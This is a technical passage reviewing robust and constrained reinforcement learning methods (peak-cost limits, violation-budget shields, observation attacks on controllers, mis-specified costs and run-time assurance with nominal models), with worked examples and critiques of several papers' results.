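In the two-state hazard example with q = 0.001, the expected cost is 9.0, which is within the limit of 10. But a run that fails at step T costs 100 × 0.99ᵀ, which exceeds the limit if T is below 230, and about one run in five fails that early. Discounting also gives late failures little weight, since one at step 1,000 adds only 0.004 to the cost. The machine fails within 1,000 steps in 63 per cent of runs, and it fails eventually in all of them.

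Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, limit the highest cost along a run instead of the total. A strict version would require the cost to stay within d in every state that the policy can reach. They consider this hard to evaluate and potentially too pessimistic, so they use a recursion:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ (1−γ) c(s,a) + γ max{ c(s,a), Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V(s′) } ].

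The value V is the larger of the current cost and the expected later peak, so small costs no longer add up. The robust constraint requires V to be at most the limit d from every initial state and for every transition kernel in the uncertainty set U.

The recursion averages over actions and next states, so it can accept policies that often exceed the limit. In the paper's two-action example, with γ = 0.9, the agent can stop, for a reward of 4 and no cost, or continue, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5, and then choose again. If it continues with probability 0.8, then V = 0.4, which meets a limit of 0.4, but 80 per cent of episodes incur a cost of 0.5 at the first step. A strict peak limit would allow only stopping, which would reduce the expected discounted reward from 25.7 to 4.

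The recursion equals the true peak if the policy and the dynamics are deterministic and γ = 1. Episodes of fixed length allow γ = 1. At γ = 0.99, discounting reduces a peak of 10 that follows 100 zero-cost steps to about 3.7.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use the same example to show that a peak-cost problem can have a duality gap even with a single known kernel. The best constrained reward is 25.7 and the dual value is 64.8. Their printed Lagrangian has a sign error that leads to a multiplier of −152, although multipliers can't be negative. Correcting the sign changes the multiplier to 152 and leaves the gap the same.

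Because of the gap, the RP-CRL method avoids multipliers. It adapts the formula that Ganguly and colleagues devised for RNPG, replacing the excess cost with the excess of V over its limit. As with RNPG, the exact solution can exceed the limit by an amount that depends on the fixed number λ. The cart-and-pole experiment used λ = 25. If the objective cost per step is between 0 and 1, this allows an excess of up to 4 at γ = 0.99, which is twice the limit. The neural-network version has no convergence guarantee.

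In that experiment, the cart had to stay within 1 unit of the centre. Outside this region, the cost was the cart's distance from the centre, and ending the episode early had a cost of 10. The cost limit of 2 therefore let the cart go twice as far from the centre as the edge of the safe region. Gravity varied at random with a standard deviation of 0.5 in training and 2.0 in the test. RP-CRL had a peak cost of zero in the test, while a primal-dual method exceeded the limit. A policy trained with the same formula but without gravity changes also met the limit, so much of the safety gain over the primal-dual method may come from the formula rather than from robust training.

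A second test limited the joint torques of the simulated HalfCheetah robot. RP-CRL met the limit and earned the highest reward under altered gravity, but the gravity changes were smaller in the test than in training. The gravity was not chosen to do the most harm in either test.

### Shields with a violation budget

A shield restricts an agent's choices while it acts, both during training and after deployment. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build one in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that keeps the probability of ever breaking a safety rule at or below p for every kernel in a set. The rules can involve time, as in one of their grid worlds, where an agent that touches a bomb must reach a medic within 10 steps and stay there for one more.

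The construction starts with a table β(s), an upper bound on the worst-case probability of a violation from state s if the agent plays as safely as it can. Robust dynamic programming computes it:

β(s) = 1 in violating states, and otherwise β(s) = minₐ max_{p∈U(s,a)} Σ p(s′) β(s′).

The shield also tracks a violation budget, which starts at p. Before each step, the agent chooses its action probabilities and assigns each possible next state a new budget, which must be at least the value of β at that state. The shield accepts these choices only if the worst-case expected new budget does not exceed the current one.

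For example, suppose a drone has a crash-probability budget of 0.05. Landing ends the task and has a worst-case crash probability of 0.01, while flying another leg has a worst-case crash probability of 0.03. Flying a leg and then landing needs 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01 = 0.0397, so the shield allows it. If the leg succeeds, the remaining budget is at most 0.02/0.97 = 0.0206. Flying a second leg and then landing would again need 0.0397, so the shield blocks the drone from choosing the second leg with certainty. The drone may still fly it with probability 0.36 and land otherwise.

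Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows satisfies the rule with the required probability under every kernel in the set. If β is exact and the way the shield groups states meets a mild condition, the best policy it allows earns as much reward as the best safe policy. These policies use the budget as memory, so they are generally not stationary.

The guarantee is still an average over runs, since it limits the probability that a run contains a violation. It doesn't account for how severe the violation is, and it doesn't discount later violations. In the hazard example, failure is certain in the long run, so no shield with p below 1 exists, even though the expected discounted cost is within its limit. Shields therefore suit tasks that end or in which the agent can stay somewhere safe.

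The uncertainty set comes from data, with an exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval for each transition probability and the error allowance divided among all transitions. Data alone can't rule out a transition that was never observed, so the designer must either know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for every real one. With a minimum of 0.001 and an error allowance of 5 per cent for one state and action, it takes about 3,700 samples with the same outcome to exclude any other. Those samples can't rule out a rarer failure, and the guarantee does not hold if one exists.

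The experiments used six environments and between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could be built, and their reward rose towards that of a shield with full knowledge of the dynamics. Shields built by treating observed frequencies as exact often gave higher reward but frequently missed the safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. In one version of Pacman, small samples left so much uncertainty that no robust shield existed.

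These measurements cover too few episodes to confirm the strictest rule, which had to hold in 99 per cent of episodes, so the evidence for that safety level is the theorem. Three training runs contributed 15 episodes each, and a policy that broke the rule in 2 per cent of episodes would have about a 40 per cent chance of completing all 45 without a violation.

### Corrupted observations

Suppose a robot's policy π is to drive fast on dry floors and slowly on ice, but a camera fault makes ice look dry, so the robot drives fast on ice. The kernel may match the nominal model exactly, but robust evaluation does not cover this error because it assumes the robot takes the action that π prescribes for the true state. A designer could include such errors in the kernel set by letting "slow" have the effects of "fast", but every policy would then look as dangerous on ice as the fastest one.

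Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, put the worst case on the observation instead. Let Ω(s) be the set of actions that a deterministic policy might take in true state s when an attacker can shift its observation by up to a radius ε. The worst-case cost then satisfies

Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) max_{a′∈Ω(s′)} Q(s′,a′).

The update is a contraction, as in robust evaluation, but here the kernel is fixed and the adversary chooses among the actions it can trick the policy into taking. Protecting against errors in the kernel as well would require a second maximum, over kernels. The printed training target uses a minimum over actions instead of the maximum, so running it as written would estimate the best case.

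TCRL targets "temporally coupled" attacks, in which the false shift changes gradually from one step to the next and can grow over time. The equation above already covers such attacks if they stay within the radius, because it allows any shift of that size at every step. The specifically temporal part of TCRL discourages correlation between successive rewards, and sudden changes in their spread, to make the reward harder for an attacker to predict.

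Xu and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a car follows a circle or runs between boundaries. The table gives average costs over 10 random seeds. The rival method was trained against an attacker that maximises cost without temporal coupling.

| Task | Ordinary training, coupled attack | Rival, coupled attack | TCRL, coupled attack | Rival, max-cost attack | TCRL, max-cost attack |
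|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 75.44 | 25.32 | 3.84 | 8.58 | 15.56 |
| Ball, run | 241.54 | 29.32 | 1.56 | 4.58 | 6.62 |
| Car, circle | 2.72 | 2.80 | 2.38 | 2.74 | 7.58 |
| Car, run | 30.78 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

TCRL has the lowest cost under the coupled attack in every task, though for the car on the circle the difference is well within the variation between runs. Under the max-cost attack, the competing method does better in every task, as expected, since it was trained against that attacker.

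The coupled attack was probably far from the worst case for TCRL. It aims to lower reward and raise cost, with more weight on reward, yet TCRL's policies earned between 6 and 18 per cent more reward under attack than without one. Xu and colleagues attribute this to TCRL's cautious behaviour, but an attacker that can leave the observations unchanged should never do worse on its own objective than no attack would. The max-cost attack raised TCRL's cost more than the coupled attack did in all four tasks, so its results are a better guide to how safe the method is.

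Training against one attacker may not protect against another. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) found that adversarial training gave inconsistent protection against its attack. Regularisation, which trains a policy to act similarly on similar observations, did reduce the cost the attack caused.

### Harm that the cost function omits

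*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a minimal example of a wrong cost function. An agent chooses once between a safe action, with no reward and no cost, and an unsafe one, with a reward of 1 and a true cost of 1. The cost limit is zero. The data used to learn the cost contained no examples of the harm, so the learned cost of both actions is zero, and the agent picks the unsafe one.

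Measuring the real cost after each round reveals the violation, and the Lagrange multiplier rises. But the multiplier is applied to the learned cost, which is the same for both actions, so even a very large multiplier gives the agent no reason to switch.

Enlarging the set of transition kernels doesn't help either. If every cost is zero, the worst-case cost is zero under any kernel. In a longer task, a larger set can add transitions to states that do have a cost, but it may add them for harmless actions too. Suppose the agent repeats the choice at every step, neither action ever leads to the failed state in the nominal model, and the limit is now 10. With γ = 0.99 and a total-variation radius of 0.001, both actions have a computed worst-case cost of 9.0, so the agent takes the unsafe one for its reward. Once the radius exceeds 0.00112, both actions exceed the limit, so no radius excludes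 only the unsafe action.

The direct remedy is an uncertainty set over costs. Chow, Pavone and colleagues (2015), in *Trading Safety Versus Performance*, used one to plan the deployment of a robot swarm, where the constrained cost was travel time and faster robots failed more often. The true cost of each state and action is c(s,a) + ε(s,a), with

0 ≤ ε(s,a) ≤ ε̄(s,a) and Σ ε(s,a) ≤ Γ.

The designer specifies the largest possible error ε̄ for each pair. The designer also sets a total error budget Γ, because the costs are unlikely to all be at their worst at once.

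This problem is much easier than one with uncertain kernels. The occupancy measure μ doesn't depend on the costs, so the flow equations stay the same, and the adversary simply spends Γ on the pairs the agent visits most. Linear-programming duality gives the largest extra cost as

min_{z≥0} [ Γz + Σ ε̄(s,a) max( μ(s,a) − z, 0 ) ],

which fits into the ordinary linear program with one additional variable for each pair and one for z. The duality gap and the hardness results for uncertain kernels don't arise.

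Choosing ε̄ is difficult. In the one-step example, setting it to 1 for the unsafe action and 0 for the safe one excludes the unsafe action. Setting it to 0 for both does not correct the mistake. Setting it to 1 for both, with Γ = 1, leaves no feasible policy at a limit of zero, because even choosing each action with probability 0.5 has a worst-case cost of 0.5. The designer therefore has to know which actions might be harmful. Cost sets work well when the size of a harm is uncertain, such as a travel time that may be longer than expected, but poorly when nobody has thought of the harm.

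*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) infers both the cost function and the threshold from preferences. People judge behaviour instead of writing down costs, which may be easier for them. The method still can't reveal a harm that people don't notice when comparing behaviour, or one that never appears in the behaviour they compare.

### Run-time checks that use the nominal model

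*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes shields, which reject or replace unsafe commands, from run-time assurance, which monitors a learned controller and switches to a trusted backup when the system leaves its operating range. Many such checks need a model to predict what an action will do.

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) tests how well run-time assurance works when its model is wrong. The policy balances a pendulum by choosing both the torque and how long to hold it, between 0.05 and 0.4 seconds. Before each action, a safety layer uses a simplified nominal model to predict the pendulum's next angle. If the predicted angle is too large, a conventional backup controller takes over and holds its torque for only 0.05 seconds. The researchers then changed the pendulum's mass without changing the policy, the safety layer or the backup controller.

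| Mass relative to nominal | Steps with intervention | With varied masses in training | Average holding time, original policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30.48% | 0% | 0.246 s |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.04% | 0.396 s |
| 1.3 | 4.99% | 6.42% | 0.349 s |

A lighter pendulum swings faster than the nominal model predicts, so the policy holds its torque for too long and the layer often has to intervene. All 100 episodes at 0.7 times the nominal mass stayed stable. This is good evidence that the backup works, although a failure rate of up to 3 per cent is consistent with 100 successes.

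The intervention rate counts only the dangers that the layer detected. The layer's predictions contain the same error as the model, so on the lighter pendulum it underestimates how far the next swing will go and may react late. It has little room to do so, because the backup takes over only 1.9 degrees below the angle at which it would run out of torque. The formal stability proof assumes the nominal mass. A classical controller that used the nominal model to decide how long to wait between updates failed at 0.7 times the nominal mass.

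Training on masses between 0.6 and 1.4 times the nominal value removed the interventions for the lighter pendulum but not for the heavier one. This training changed the policy but did not correct the safety layer's model, so the layer would be no better at catching the new policy's errors.

Some safety layers adjust an action just enough to make its predicted outcome safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) warns that if the prediction comes from a nominal simulator that differs from the real system, the adjustment can push the action in the wrong direction. The paper proposes a critic that learns the safety of each action from recorded transitions, including those from randomised simulators, so it needs no separate prediction of the next state. The critic's estimates then depend on how well those transitions represent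 the real system.

A check can also fail because it shares inputs with the controller. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that a filter fed by the planner's corrupted camera stream or map can make the same mistake as the planner. In the robot-on-ice example, a second program reading the same camera would also report a dry floor, but a wheel-slip sensor might not.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes a method that updates the model while the system runs by inferring the current dynamics from recent behaviour. The method predicts the outcome of each candidate action and widens the safety margin when its predictions are uncertain. It would suit the lighter pendulum, whose faster swing shows up in every measurement, but it is less suited to a rare failure, because a machine that has not yet failed produces nearly the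 same data whether its hazard is 0.001 or 0.002.
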